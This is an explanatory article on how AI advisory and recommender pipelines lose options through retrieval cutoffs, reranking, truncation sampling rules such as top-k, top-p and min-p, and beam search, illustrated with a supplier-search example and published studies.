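# How AI advisory systems drop unlikely options before anyone judges them

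## What is an AI advisory pipeline, and where can an option drop out unseen?

An AI advisory pipeline is a chain of programs that takes a person's question and a large stock of possible answers and returns a short recommendation. Online shops, video platforms and AI assistants that look things up before replying use some version of it. The early programs are fast but crude, and they process every possible answer. The later ones are slower and more accurate, and they process only what the early ones pass along. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) lists YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest among the platforms with a two-stage design. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a course page for engineers, describes a common arrangement with three stages: candidate generation shrinks a large pool to a small subset, scoring ranks the subset,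 and re-ranking adjusts the order for factors such as diversity and freshness.

An option here is a distinct course of action, product, diagnosis or answer that the system could recommend. Different wordings of the same recommendation count as one option. A candidate set is the set of options that one stage passes to the next, or to the final judge. It usually shrinks at each hand-over, and the person who asked for advice sees only the options left at the end.

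### One request, 10,000 suppliers

A small pump manufacturer has lost its source of machined valve bodies and asks an AI adviser for a new supplier. The adviser searches a directory of 10,000 suppliers. A retriever picks out the 200 whose descriptions best match the request. A slower, more accurate model called a reranker scores those 200 and passes on the top 20. It can reorder candidates but cannot add any. A language model then reads the 20 profiles and writes an answer that names three.

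The figures are invented but typical. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) gives 50 to 1,000 documents as the usual range for a reranker's input. The service also exists. Digital Commerce 360 describes a toolkit from the wholesale marketplace Alibaba.com that takes a buyer's target price, lead time and specifications, finds matching suppliers, contacts several at once and compares their offers. Alibaba says the wider platform, Accio Work, has more than 10 million monthly users.

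The retriever in the example uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, a product or a user, computed so that similar things get similar numbers. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (Raja, Vats and colleagues, 2025) defines a recommender system's candidate set as every item whose embedding is similar enough to the user's to pass a threshold. The reranker gives each candidate a single number, its ranking score, and the system sorts the candidates by that score.

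In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a language model is given retrieved documents before it writes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in its documentation that RAG is only as effective as the knowledge base and the material retrieved from it.

The language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a next-token probability distribution, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the pick. At temperatures near zero, the program picks the most probable token almost every time, while higher temperatures make it more likely to pick less probable ones.

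A supplier can drop out of this pipeline at four points:

1. At the retrieval cutoff, 9,800 of the 10,000 suppliers leave.
2. At the ranking cutoff, 180 of the remaining 200 leave.
3. While the language model writes, a sampling rule limits which tokens the program may draw, or a beam search carries a few partial answers forward and discards the rest. Either can shut out a supplier whose profile the model has just read.
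4. The final answer has room for three names, so 17 of the 20 go unmentioned, including any that came close.

Most of these cuts are truncation, which sets the chance of every candidate below some cutoff to zero. If the cutoff keeps 200 suppliers, the 201st cannot appear in the answer unless another route brings it back.

### Why designers cut the list

The first reason to use a retriever before a ranker is to save computation and time. A retriever can compute the embeddings of all 10,000 suppliers in advance, so it has little left to do when a request arrives. A ranker usually takes the features of the user and the item together. Hron and colleagues explain that its computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of items it scores while the user waits. Ranking all 10,000 suppliers would take about 50 times as much computation as ranking 200.

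The arithmetic is worse for language models, whose usage, limits and costs are all measured in tokens, according to the University of Virginia's guide to these models. If each supplier's profile takes 500 tokens, 20 profiles take 10,000 tokens and the full directory takes five million. The full directory may not fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, which Anthropic's *Glossary* compares to a working memory.

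Even with unlimited money and memory, a designer might want a shortlist, because models can choose worse from a long list than from a short one. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) studied how to pick the right capability from a registry that grows to thousands of entries. As the registry grew, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.12 for a language model given the whole registry, but only from 0.85 to 0.70 for a reranker that always saw exactly 15 entries. Similarly, in document search, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) reports that earlier studies found reranking a good top 20 can match or beat reranking a top 100.

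The 0.70 applies only to queries for which the right entry had reached the shortlist, about 56% of the total. The pipeline as a whole therefore put the right entry first about 39% of the time (0.56 × 0.70). The 56% measures coverage, which is whether a suitable option enters the candidate set, and the 0.70 measures selection, which is whether the system chooses that option once it is there. A shortlist improves selection but reduces coverage, because it leaves out some suitable options.

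### Rejected, or never judged

Four suppliers are missing from the manufacturer's answer. The language model read Abbott's profile, compared its prices and lead times with the others', and left it out. The reranker ranked Brandt 60th, and the retriever ranked Castell 900th. Dorn is not in the directory.

Only Abbott was rejected in the buyer's sense of the word, after being compared with its rivals on the matters the buyer cares about. Castell was scored on how closely its description resembled the request, but no step in the pipeline checked its prices. Dorn received no score. Brandt falls somewhere in between, since the reranker scored its profile against the request. Whether that counts as a judgement depends on what the profile contained and what the reranker's training rewarded.

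The four cases look identical to the manufacturer. The three names in the answer are at most the best three of 20, but the manufacturer could easily take them for the best three of 10,000. Asking why Castell is missing may not help, because the language model has neither Castell's profile nor a record that the retriever dropped it.

Options can still drop out unseen when a person makes the final decision. Alibaba.com's toolkit requires the user's approval for prices, terms and purchase orders, and Digital Commerce 360 quotes the company's president, Kuo Zhang, as saying, "The founder still makes the decision." But by then the agent has already chosen which suppliers to contact, so the founder can approve or reject only the offers from those suppliers.

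### Unlikely, rare and poor

It is tempting to reply that the pipeline dropped Castell because Castell was no good. That runs together three separate properties of an option.

A tail option is an option that the generating or retrieving stage gives a low probability or score. That score depends on the model and the wording of the request, so a tail option need not be rare or poor. Rarity depends on facts such as how few firms machine valve bodies or how seldom anyone orders from them, and whether a supplier is poor depends on what this manufacturer needs. A large, well-known firm can be a tail option because its profile uses the term "flow-control components" and the request did not. A rare specialist can come first if the request happens to name its specialty, and a bad supplier can rank high if its profile is excellent.

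The properties overlap, and a low score is often right. Most of the 9,800 suppliers that the retriever drops presumably make something else. But scores also fall for reasons unrelated to merit. Many recommender systems learn an item's embedding from past interactions, such as clicks and purchases. A new item has no such history, so its embedding starts out poorly set or undefined and the predictions based on it degrade, as Raja and colleagues explain. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. In such a system, a supplier that joined the directory last month can score low because nobody has bought from it yet, and the low score will then keep it from getting buyers.

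Rare firms can also be missing before the pipeline starts, as Dorn was. Qi, Qi and Wagh (2026) observe in *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery* that commercial databases such as Dun & Bradstreet cover only a fraction of active firms and represent sub-tier suppliers in niche sectors especially badly. Those are the small companies that sell to other suppliers, and a pump maker looking for machined parts might well want one. The directory of 10,000 is itself a candidate set that somebody assembled with its own cutoff.

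### No better than the best candidate

However good the final judge, it cannot choose something better than the best option in front of it. Put a value on each supplier, out of 100, for what it would really be worth to the manufacturer. Say that the best of the 10,000 is worth 90, the best of the 20 is worth 75, and the one that the language model puts first is worth 70. The manufacturer ends up 20 points short, and the shortfall splits in two:

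(90 − 75) + (75 − 70) = 15 + 5

Hron and colleagues use this split as the basic equation for two-stage systems. Nominator regret, named after the programs that nominate candidates, is the gap between the best option overall and the best candidate. Ranker regret is the gap between the best candidate and the actual choice. A flawless language model would recover the 5 points lost in ranking but not the 15 lost in nomination.

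Whether nominator regret or ranker regret is larger depends on the system. In simulations on Amazon product data, where each nominator proposed one candidate, Hron and colleagues found that nominator regret dominated when there were few nominators and ranker regret came to dominate as their number grew. The ceiling set by the nominators can also be high. About a tenth of the options in those simulations earned the full reward, and at that rate even ten random picks from separate pools will include at least one of them about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The cutoffs do the manufacturer very little harm if a thousand of the listed suppliers can make the valve body equally well, but they do more if only a few can.

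Wang (2026) proves this limit for ranked lists in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*. The test hides the last item in each user's history and checks whether the system recommends it. The score, NDCG@10, is 1 if the hidden item comes first, less if it comes lower in the top ten, and 0 if it falls outside the top ten. Under the theorem, a reranker's average score cannot exceed the share of users whose hidden item was among the candidates the reranker received. On Amazon's film and television data, that share was 2.95% with 100 candidates, so even a perfect reranker of those candidates could not average more than 0.0295. Across eight datasets of products, films and news, the first 100 candidates contained between 2% and 19% of the relevant items.

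Wang acknowledges that the theorem is unsurprising. It is useful for the numbers it provides and for showing which candidate set limits the result. If a reranker receives 100 items but has room to read only 30, its best possible result depends on those 30. In the supplier example, the language model can do no better than the best of the 20 suppliers, however good the other 180 retrieved suppliers were.

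A miss in this test does not always hurt the user. The hidden item is one the user went on to choose, but other items on the list might have served just as well. Wang also makes no claim about production systems, which have richer data and higher recall. Reranking was also weak. On the Amazon beauty products, every reranker achieved less than 16% of what its own candidates allowed. Better coverage is necessary for a better answer, but here a retriever that found more of the right items did not raise the final score.

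Sometimes the missing option ranks not far below the cutoff. On a mathematics search task, *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) reports that 87% of the right documents were among the retriever's first 1,000 results, but only 41% were among its first 100. A reranker that receives only the first 100 results cannot recover the other 59% of the right documents.

Common ways of testing rerankers hide all this from their developers. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026), for instance, defines its recall target over only the relevant documents in the candidate pool, so a document the retriever missed does not count against the reranker. This is fair to the reranker but a poor measure of the whole pipeline. Some recommendation studies go further and guarantee that the right item is in the scored set. When Wang replaced such a guarantee with real retrieval on three Amazon datasets, scores fell by 92% to 95%.

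Wang's theorem applies to rerankers that can only rearrange what they receive. A language model that writes free text can also name a supplier that no retriever returned, because the name occurred in its training data. The limit still holds, but the candidate set now includes every supplier the model can write, and that set depends on how the program picks each token.

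## How do top-k, top-p and similar sampling rules make some answers impossible?

A language model's next-token probabilities start out as raw scores, called logits, one for each token. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(x) = e^(l(x)/T) / Σ e^(l(y)/T)

Here l(x) is the logit of token x, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An exponential is never zero, so every token starts with a positive probability. An option is reachable if it has a positive probability of appearing in the output, given the whole pipeline and its settings. If the program sampled directly from P, every supplier whose name can be written in the model's tokens would be reachable.

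Many programs apply a sampling rule first. The rule picks an allowed set of tokens, A, and discards the others. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write all such rules in one form:

P′(x) = P(x) / Z if x is in A, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the tokens in A. Dividing by Z, called renormalisation, makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. This spreads the discarded tokens' probability over the remaining tokens in proportion to their original probabilities.

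### Seven names

The rules differ in how they choose A:

- Top-k sampling allows the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, sorts the tokens from most to least probable and allows the first j, where j is the smallest number for which P(x₁) + … + P(xⱼ) ≥ p.
- Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues proposed in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), allows every token with P(x) ≥ b × P(x₁), where x₁ is the most probable token and b is a setting such as 0.1.
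- Epsilon sampling allows every token with P(x) > ε.
- Eta sampling allows every token with P(x) > η, where η = min(ε, √ε × e^(−h)). The h stands for the entropy of the distribution, which is low when one token dominates and high when many tokens share the probability.

Hewitt and colleagues introduced epsilon and eta sampling, which keep every token whose probability is above a threshold, however many there are.

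Suppose the pump manufacturer's adviser has written "I recommend" and is about to name a supplier. Seven names, each a single token for simplicity, have probabilities of 0.50, 0.22, 0.12, 0.07, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. Top-k at k = 3 keeps three names. Top-p at 0.9 keeps four, because the first three add up to 0.84 and the first four to 0.91. Min-p at 0.1 also keeps four, because its threshold is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. A floor of 0.03 keeps six if it includes names with a probability of exactly 0.03. Epsilon sampling uses a strict inequality, so it would keep only five.

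The seventh supplier, Gale, has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 100 draws from the untruncated distribution. Under any of the four rules at these settings, Gale never appears, however many draws the program makes. Top-3 also raises the leading supplier's probability from 50% to about 60% (0.50 / 0.84), so a buyer who ran the request many times would see that supplier more often than the model's own probabilities imply.

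The k and the floor in this example are much stricter than usual. Researchers often test k = 50 and floors below 0.001, and either would keep all seven names. But top-p at 0.9 is an ordinary setting, and it cuts Gale and two others. When a handful of names hold nearly all the probability, top-p is the stricter rule and top-k at 50 has little effect. Top-k at 50 becomes the stricter rule when thousands of words are plausible.

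### What temperature does to the list

A program can apply temperature before the sampling rule or after it. Nguyen and colleagues describe min-p in Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, two popular programs for running open models, and there temperature comes first. The rule then works on probabilities that the temperature has already flattened or sharpened. In the supplier example, with temperature first, the number of names that survive is:

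| Rule | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Floor of 0.03 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

If the program applies a temperature of 2 before truncating, Gale returns to the list under min-p and the floor, with a chance of about 6%. If it truncates first, temperature changes the odds among the remaining names but not which names remain. Top-p at 0.9, for example, then keeps the same four names at every temperature. So a user who raises the temperature to get less obvious suggestions may get them, or may get the usual ones in different proportions.

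In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for truncating before applying temperature. They say that in temperature-first designs, raising the temperature to get the variety users want among plausible tokens also admits unwanted noise from the tail. Their rule, min-k, finds the steepest relative drop in the sorted logits, giving more weight to drops near the top, and cuts there. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so it doesn't change where the steepest drop is. On mathematics problems at a temperature of 10, top-k, top-p and min-p all fell to nearly zero accuracy, while min-k kept working. However, no temperature setting can bring back an option that min-k has cut.

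### Why designers began to cut the tail

Sampling from the full distribution used to produce bad text, because it sometimes picked words from what Holtzman, Buys and colleagues called the "unreliable tail" in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They also found that searching for the most probable text was the wrong aim for open-ended writing. They proposed nucleus sampling, which in their tests was the best method then available for producing long passages that human raters judged to be good and that were about as varied as human writing.

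The tail causes errors because the program can draw from it at every step. Suppose nonsensical tokens together hold 1% of the probability each time. The chance that a 200-token answer contains at least one of them is then 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Gale's 87% comes from the same calculation, and a rule based on probability alone prevents both outcomes.

Hewitt and colleagues offered an explanation of where the nonsense comes from. For each word x that occurs in the training text, the model incurs a penalty of −log P(x), which grows without limit as P(x) approaches zero. The safe course is to leave a little probability on everything. They therefore describe a model's output as a mixture:

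P = λP* + (1 − λ)Q

P* is the true distribution of what people write next, Q is a nearly uniform distribution that spreads a little probability over all words, and λ is close to 1. On this account, truncation tries to undo the smoothing by recovering the words that P* gives some probability. One illustration uses a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it, smoothed with a uniform distribution. Its text turned to gibberish once it drew a word that the unsmoothed model gave no probability, because the new sequence of words had never occurred in training and the next word could be drawn only from the uniform distribution.

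The same account shows where the common rules fail. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 removed every other continuation. In general, top-p can discard a word with a probability of up to 1 − p, which is high for a single word in a vocabulary of 50,000. An epsilon floor fails when many words are plausible. After "The", more than ten thousand are, each with a tiny probability. If 10,000 words were equally likely, at 0.0001 each, an epsilon floor of 0.0009 would exclude them all. Eta sampling lowers its threshold to 0.000003 in that case and keeps them.

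Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that discarding tokens below a threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero true probability. The guarantee doesn't show how many other tokens with nonzero true probability were discarded, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that no allowed set smaller than the whole vocabulary is certain to contain all of them. The true distribution, P*, also describes what people write rather than what is good advice, so a supplier that few people write about has a low probability under P* too.

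### Words that people chose and the rules forbid

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues measured the loss in *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026). They took 5,261 English texts by human writers: fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports. At each position, a language model read the text so far and computed its probabilities for the next token. The researchers then checked whether a given sampling rule would have allowed the token that the writer had in fact used. The exclusion rate is the share of positions where it would not:

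exclusion rate = (number of the writer's tokens outside A) / (total number of the writer's tokens)

The measure only counts words that somebody chose and that the model could not have produced under the sampling rule, so it requires no theory of how people write and no judgment of quality.

Averaged over five open models with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters (GPT2-XL, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Falcon2-11B), top-k at k = 10 excluded about 18% of the writers' tokens. Top-k at k = 50 and top-p at 0.9 each excluded 8%. Always taking the most probable token, which is top-k with k = 1, would have excluded half. People mostly write the expected word but occasionally write one ranked far lower, so the median rank of a writer's token was 1 or 2, while the mean was between 50 and 155, depending on the type of text.

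The models' training data probably included much of the fiction and Wikipedia text, which would make the writers' words more predictable than those in new text. As a check, the researchers tested a news passage about events of January 2026, after the training data of all the models ended. At k = 10, the two models with reported results excluded 24.6% and 14.8% of the passage's tokens, compared with an average of 15.7% for the news reports. One passage is not enough to establish how much the main figures understate the loss, but it does show that the loss also occurs with new text.

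The excluded words were disproportionately the ones that carry meaning. In a separate analysis of 600 passages with three smaller GPT-2 models, top-k at k = 10 excluded 42.4% of content-word tokens, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and 12.0% of function-word tokens, such as "the" and "of". Raising k to 50 reduced the exclusion rate to 2.7% for function words, but only to 24.4% for content words. At k = 10, the rate for proper nouns, which include supplier names, was 35.4%, lower than for verbs or adverbs, which both exceeded 50%. These percentages are specific to the small models tested, but the gap between content and function words appeared in every combination of model and text type.

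Garcés Arias and colleagues then compared rules on the five main models, recording how many tokens each rule allowed on average:

| Rule | Writers' tokens excluded | Average tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 50 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.9 | 8.8% | 91 |
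| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 54.9% | 8 |

(The 8.8% for top-p at 0.9 was calculated slightly differently from the 8% above.) When the floors allowed about as many tokens as top-p at 0.9, they excluded roughly half as many of the writers' words. In all five models, both floors had a setting that excluded fewer of the writers' words than top-p at 0.9 while allowing fewer tokens on average.

The researchers attribute the gain to floors lengthening the list of allowed words wherever many are plausible. That fits the comparison with top-k, but the examples from Hewitt and colleagues suggest a different reason for the gain over top-p. Top-p keeps thousands of unneeded words after a word like "The" and removes far too many after a word like "Donald", while a floor keeps fewer words after "The" and more after "Donald". Most of the variation between rules comes from how much probability they discard,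 which is close to the share of the writers' words they exclude. Top-p at 0.9 kept 92% of the probability on average and excluded 8.8% of the writers' words, while the 0.0003 floor kept 96% and excluded 4.2%.

Locally typical sampling was meant to select words more as people do, but it did not help. It ranks tokens by how close their surprise, −log P(x), is to the entropy of the distribution, then adds them in that order until they hold a share τ of the probability. Among the seven suppliers, the second name comes closest. With τ at 0.2, the rule would keep only that name and drop the favourite as too predictable. With τ at 0.9, it keeps the same four names as top-p. The two rules also gave nearly the same results across the study, differing by no more than 0.1 percentage points in any model. Locally typical sampling cannot recover surprising words because their surprise is too far above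 the entropy.

There is solid evidence about what these rules exclude, but little about whether the excluded words should be restored. The models were small and none was recent. The passages ran to at most 256 tokens, and none was advice. Nobody rated text generated with the floors, although Hewitt and colleagues had earlier reported that human judges found long documents from eta sampling more plausible. The study mainly examined why software can tell machine text from human text. The floors made text from Qwen2-7B harder to detect but had no consistent effect on text from GPT2-XL.

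### When a lost token is a lost option

If a rule excludes 8% of a writer's tokens and the exclusions are independent, a 20-token sentence would survive intact only 19% of the time (0.92²⁰). Garcés Arias and colleagues warn against such calculations because exclusions can depend on one another. The calculation also measures whether the exact wording survives, but the manufacturer cares only which supplier the answer names, not whether it uses "lead time" or "turnaround".

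An option's chance of appearing is the sum of the chances of all the wordings that express it, so the option remains possible if the sampling rule leaves even one of them available. If the rule cuts "refurbish" at the start of a sentence about an old pump, the model may still give the same advice by writing "repair" or "have the existing unit rebuilt". For options that can be worded in many ways, token exclusion rates are likely to overstate how often those options are lost, perhaps by a great deal.

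Names have far fewer wordings. "Gale" has one spelling, and there is no synonym for a part number or a drug's brand name. A long name also has to pass several cuts, because it consists of several tokens and each must be in the allowed set at its step. As in the "Donald" example, a supplier called Donald Pryce could pass the first cut and fail the second. Including the supplier's profile in the context should help, since a model is more likely to generate a name that has just appeared there.

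An early word can also determine the whole answer. If the reply must open with "Yes" or "No" and the rule cuts "No", the reply will leave out every argument for "No" unless the model reverses itself later. A form that asks for one supplier in one field is equally restrictive. A free-form reply gives each option more chances to appear, because the model might compare several firms before it recommends one.

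Gale is unreachable when the adviser names one supplier, but this adviser names three, and the longer list can bring Gale within reach. The figures here assume that the model never repeats a name and that the remaining names share the freed probability in proportion. If the first choice is the favourite, Gale's probability for the second place doubles to 0.04, which is above the floor of 0.03. Under min-p, Gale becomes reachable for the third place if the two leading names have taken the first two. By the third place, top-k at 3 can reach no further than the fifth name and top-p at 0.9 no further than the sixth, so both rules still exclude Gale. Asking for a longer list is therefore an easy way around some cutoffs, but it doesn't help a supplier whose profile never reached the model.

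### The dispute over min-p

Min-p is more disputed than the other rules. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that it improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures, and their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it supports neither claim.

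Min-p's most striking results come at very high temperatures. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, Mistral 7B scored 24.6% with min-p at a temperature of 3 and 0.5% with top-p. The output with min-p was usefully orderly enough to contain an answer, but guessing would also score about 25%, so min-p preserved no visible knowledge of science. On school mathematics, min-p had a real advantage at a temperature of 1.5, scoring 18.4% against 0.7% for top-p. At 0.7, a more normal temperature, top-p was slightly ahead, 36.1% to 35.2%.

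Schaeffer and colleagues reran the mathematics test with nine models, 31 temperatures and six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. When every rule had the same amount of tuning, min-p's results were largely indistinguishable from the others'. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the format of the prompts, so Schaeffer's group repeated the test in the standard format, and min-p did better than the other rules for 2 of 12 models.

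The human ratings were even weaker evidence for min-p. In the original study, 54 people scored sets of stories for quality and diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper had left out a third of the scores, those for plain sampling without truncation. They compared min-p with the two alternatives in 12 tests, and only one result remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Nguyen and colleagues later added the missing scores and ran a second study, which they say reinforces their findings. The second study applied temperature before truncation instead of after, so it did not test quite the same sampler. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree with their reading of the new data, saying that min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did in others.

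The evidence so far suggests that min-p helps keep text coherent at high temperatures that few advisers would use, and makes little difference at ordinary ones. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that it may help at high temperatures, but note that all the rules do worse there. Neither side tested whether min-p keeps useful options that other rules cut. Garcés Arias and colleagues did not measure min-p's exclusion rate either, and list doing so as a next step.

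### Who sets the cutoff

Someone who runs an open-weight model can choose the sampling rule. The programs Transformers, vLLM and SGLang all include min-p, for example. But choosing one rule does not switch off the others. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that their main set of generated texts followed the software library's default settings, which can make the total truncation stricter than the one setting a researcher reports. If a default of top-3 were still active in the supplier example, a developer who set top-p to 0.95, expecting five names, would get three.

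Developers who use a model through a company's interface may not be able to choose these settings. In its 2025 guide to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic told developers to set temperature or top-p but not both. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 reject any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, and Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can also reject such requests. The older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many companies' models, documents the same restriction on temperature and top-p for Claude Fable 5.1.

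Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a different control that developers now have, an effort setting that determines how deeply the model thinks before and during its reply. The default is medium. More thinking might bring up a supplier that a short answer would have missed, but effort is not a cutoff, and raising it does not guarantee that any particular token becomes reachable. A developer who suspects that a sampling rule is hiding Gale can test this on an open model by loosening the rule and running the request again. If the interface has fixed settings, the developer has to rely on repeated answers or, where the company provides them, token probabilities.

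## What does beam search discard, and why can it not be recovered later?

Top-k, top-p and the other sampling rules limit a random draw. Beam search normally involves no chance at all. It looks for the most probable complete output by carrying several partial outputs forward at once. The number it keeps is the beam width, B. The program works like this:

1. Start with one empty output, whose score is zero.
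2. Extend every kept output by every possible next token.
3. Score each extension by adding the new token's log-probability to the score so far.
4. Keep the B extensions with the highest scores and delete the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the outputs are complete, then return the best one or all of them.

Adding log-probabilities ranks outputs in the same order as multiplying the probabilities themselves.

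### The winner that goes first

Suppose the supplier directory gives each firm a two-token code. The first token identifies a type of firm, and the second identifies one firm of that type. For the pump manufacturer's request, the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to types A, B and C.

| First token | Probability | Best second token | Complete code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
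| B | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

With a beam width of 2, the program keeps A and B and deletes C. The most probable firm in the directory is a C firm, but the program never computes the 0.95 because it extends only what it has kept. Type A came first because its probability is the combined probability of many fairly likely firms, while nearly all of C's probability belongs to one firm. Sampling from the full distribution would return that firm 19% of the time. Beam search at this width never returns it, and running the request again gives the same answer.

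*Speculative Decoding for Semantic-ID-Based Generative Recommendations* (2026) points out that nothing in the computation reveals such a mistake. However, the program briefly had the information needed to warn that one was possible. A complete code can't be more probable than its first token. The search deleted C, which had a probability of 0.2, and ended with a best answer of 0.15, so a code starting with C could have been better. If C's probability had been 0.1, deleting it would have been provably safe.

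*Beyond the Beam* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender built on this reasoning. It stores the scores of deleted prefixes, returns to complete up to 80 of the most promising items, and certifies its list if no remaining item could beat the last one on it. Ordinary beam search discards the prefix, and a later reranker receives only complete items, so neither can bring the C firm back.

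### Recommenders that spell out products

Chat assistants mostly don't use beam search. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), sampling is now more common for open-ended text because it produces more varied output. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, describes beam search as better suited to translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable.

Advisory systems use beam search mainly in generative recommenders. These systems give each product a semantic ID, a short sequence of code tokens, and a model reads the user's history and writes the codes of the products to recommend. *OneLA* (2026) explains that these recommenders need wide beams because they must produce hundreds of candidates rather than one best answer. The serving system in *RecoGEM* (2026) runs more than ten families of generative recommenders for over 400 million daily users.

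Related products tend to share their first tokens, so deleting one prefix can remove a whole group of them. In *Understanding Semantic IDs*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took cases in which a separate recommender ranked the user's actual next purchase among its top ten, and checked whether TIGER, a standard generative recommender, still had that product in its beam. After three tokens, the product remained in only 29.9% of these cases, on average across office and scientific products.

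A product's code depends partly on arbitrary formatting choices. When Wang, He and colleagues changed only the order of the fields in a product's text, such as putting the title before the description instead of after it, 38.4% of products received a different code on average. Field order can therefore affect which products share a prefix, and so which ones beam search discards together.

### What happens to rarely bought products

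In *ReSID*, Zou, Xing and colleagues (2026), nearly all from Alibaba's international e-commerce division, tracked popular and rarely bought products through every step of the search. Their system turns a product's text into a vector, cuts the vector into six equal parts, and replaces each part with the number of the nearest of 16 reference vectors. This gives each product a six-token code. In the more usual sequential coding, each token describes what the earlier tokens did not capture, so an early error affects all the later tokens.

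On public Amazon data, Zou and colleagues defined head items as those that were the correct answer at least 12 times in training, and tail items as those that were correct one to six times. Among 3,686 industrial products, tail items made up 54% of the catalogue but about a fifth of the purchases and other interactions. "Tail" here refers to overall popularity, so a tail item is not necessarily an unlikely option for every user, although the model tends to score such items low.

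The test hid the product each user later chose, then checked after every token whether a beam of width 20 still contained the start of that product's code. After two tokens, the beam had lost 62.5% of tail targets. By the sixth, it had lost 90.2% of tail targets and 58.7% of head targets. For office products, the final figures were 93.8% and 67.4%.

Partial matching can recover some of them. The system accepts any product whose six-token code differs from a generated code in at most three places. On the industrial products, this raised the share of tail targets the system could reach from 9.75% to 41.56%, but only 20.4% appeared in the top 200 recommendations. Allowing three mismatches is a loose standard, because even if the codes were random, each generated code would match about 16 of the 3,686 products.

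The other 58.4% of tail targets could not be recovered because the final beam contained nothing close enough to match. For 50.4%, by the fourth token, no surviving prefix could lead to a code within three mismatches of the target.

### Alibaba's remedy

ReSID therefore changes the search as well as the matching. When the program extends a prefix p by a token v, the new score is

S(p, v) = S(p) + log P̃(v | p) + β[Φ(p, v) − Φ(p)]

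P̃ is the model's probability after a popularity correction. The correction takes the token's logit and subtracts half the log of how often v followed p in the training data. Φ measures how well the products under a prefix match the user's interests on average, so the bracketed term is the improvement in that average match from adding v. The weight β is 0.4. The correction keeps popular products from filling the beam, and the relevance score keeps obscure but unsuitable products from taking their place. Partial matching then retrieves the products and ranks those with the fewest mismatches first.

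Zou and colleagues compared ReSID with six other systems that used wider beams. ReSID's beam width was 20 on the public data, against 200 for the others, and 100 on Alibaba's own data, against 300. The table gives the share of hidden products that appeared in the top 200.

| Data | Tail items: ReSID | Tail items: best other | All items: ReSID | All items: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 21.2% | 16.1% | 33.8% | 36.7% |
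| Office | 20.5% | 13.5% | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| Alibaba's own | 36.6% | 18.9% | 48.3% | 37.7% |

ReSID found more tail items everywhere, but on the public data the best rival found more items overall.

Most of the gain comes from partial matching. Without it, tail recall on the office products fell from 20.5% to 7.0%. Removing the popularity correction lowered recall only to 18.8%, and removing the relevance score lowered it to 19.3%. Part of the larger drop is due to list length. With exact matching, recall stopped rising before the 100th place, which suggests that the narrow beam had no more products to return. Within the top 50, the gap was much smaller, with recall at 8.1% with partial matching and 6.8% without it.

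The two changes to the search recovered very few lost products. Among the industrial products, the reported percentages imply that about 980 tail targets had been beyond the reach of partial matching under ordinary beam search. ReSID found 357 tail targets, but only 10 of them were from that group. It thus makes much better use of what survives in the beam, but does little to reduce the early losses that Zou and colleagues identified.

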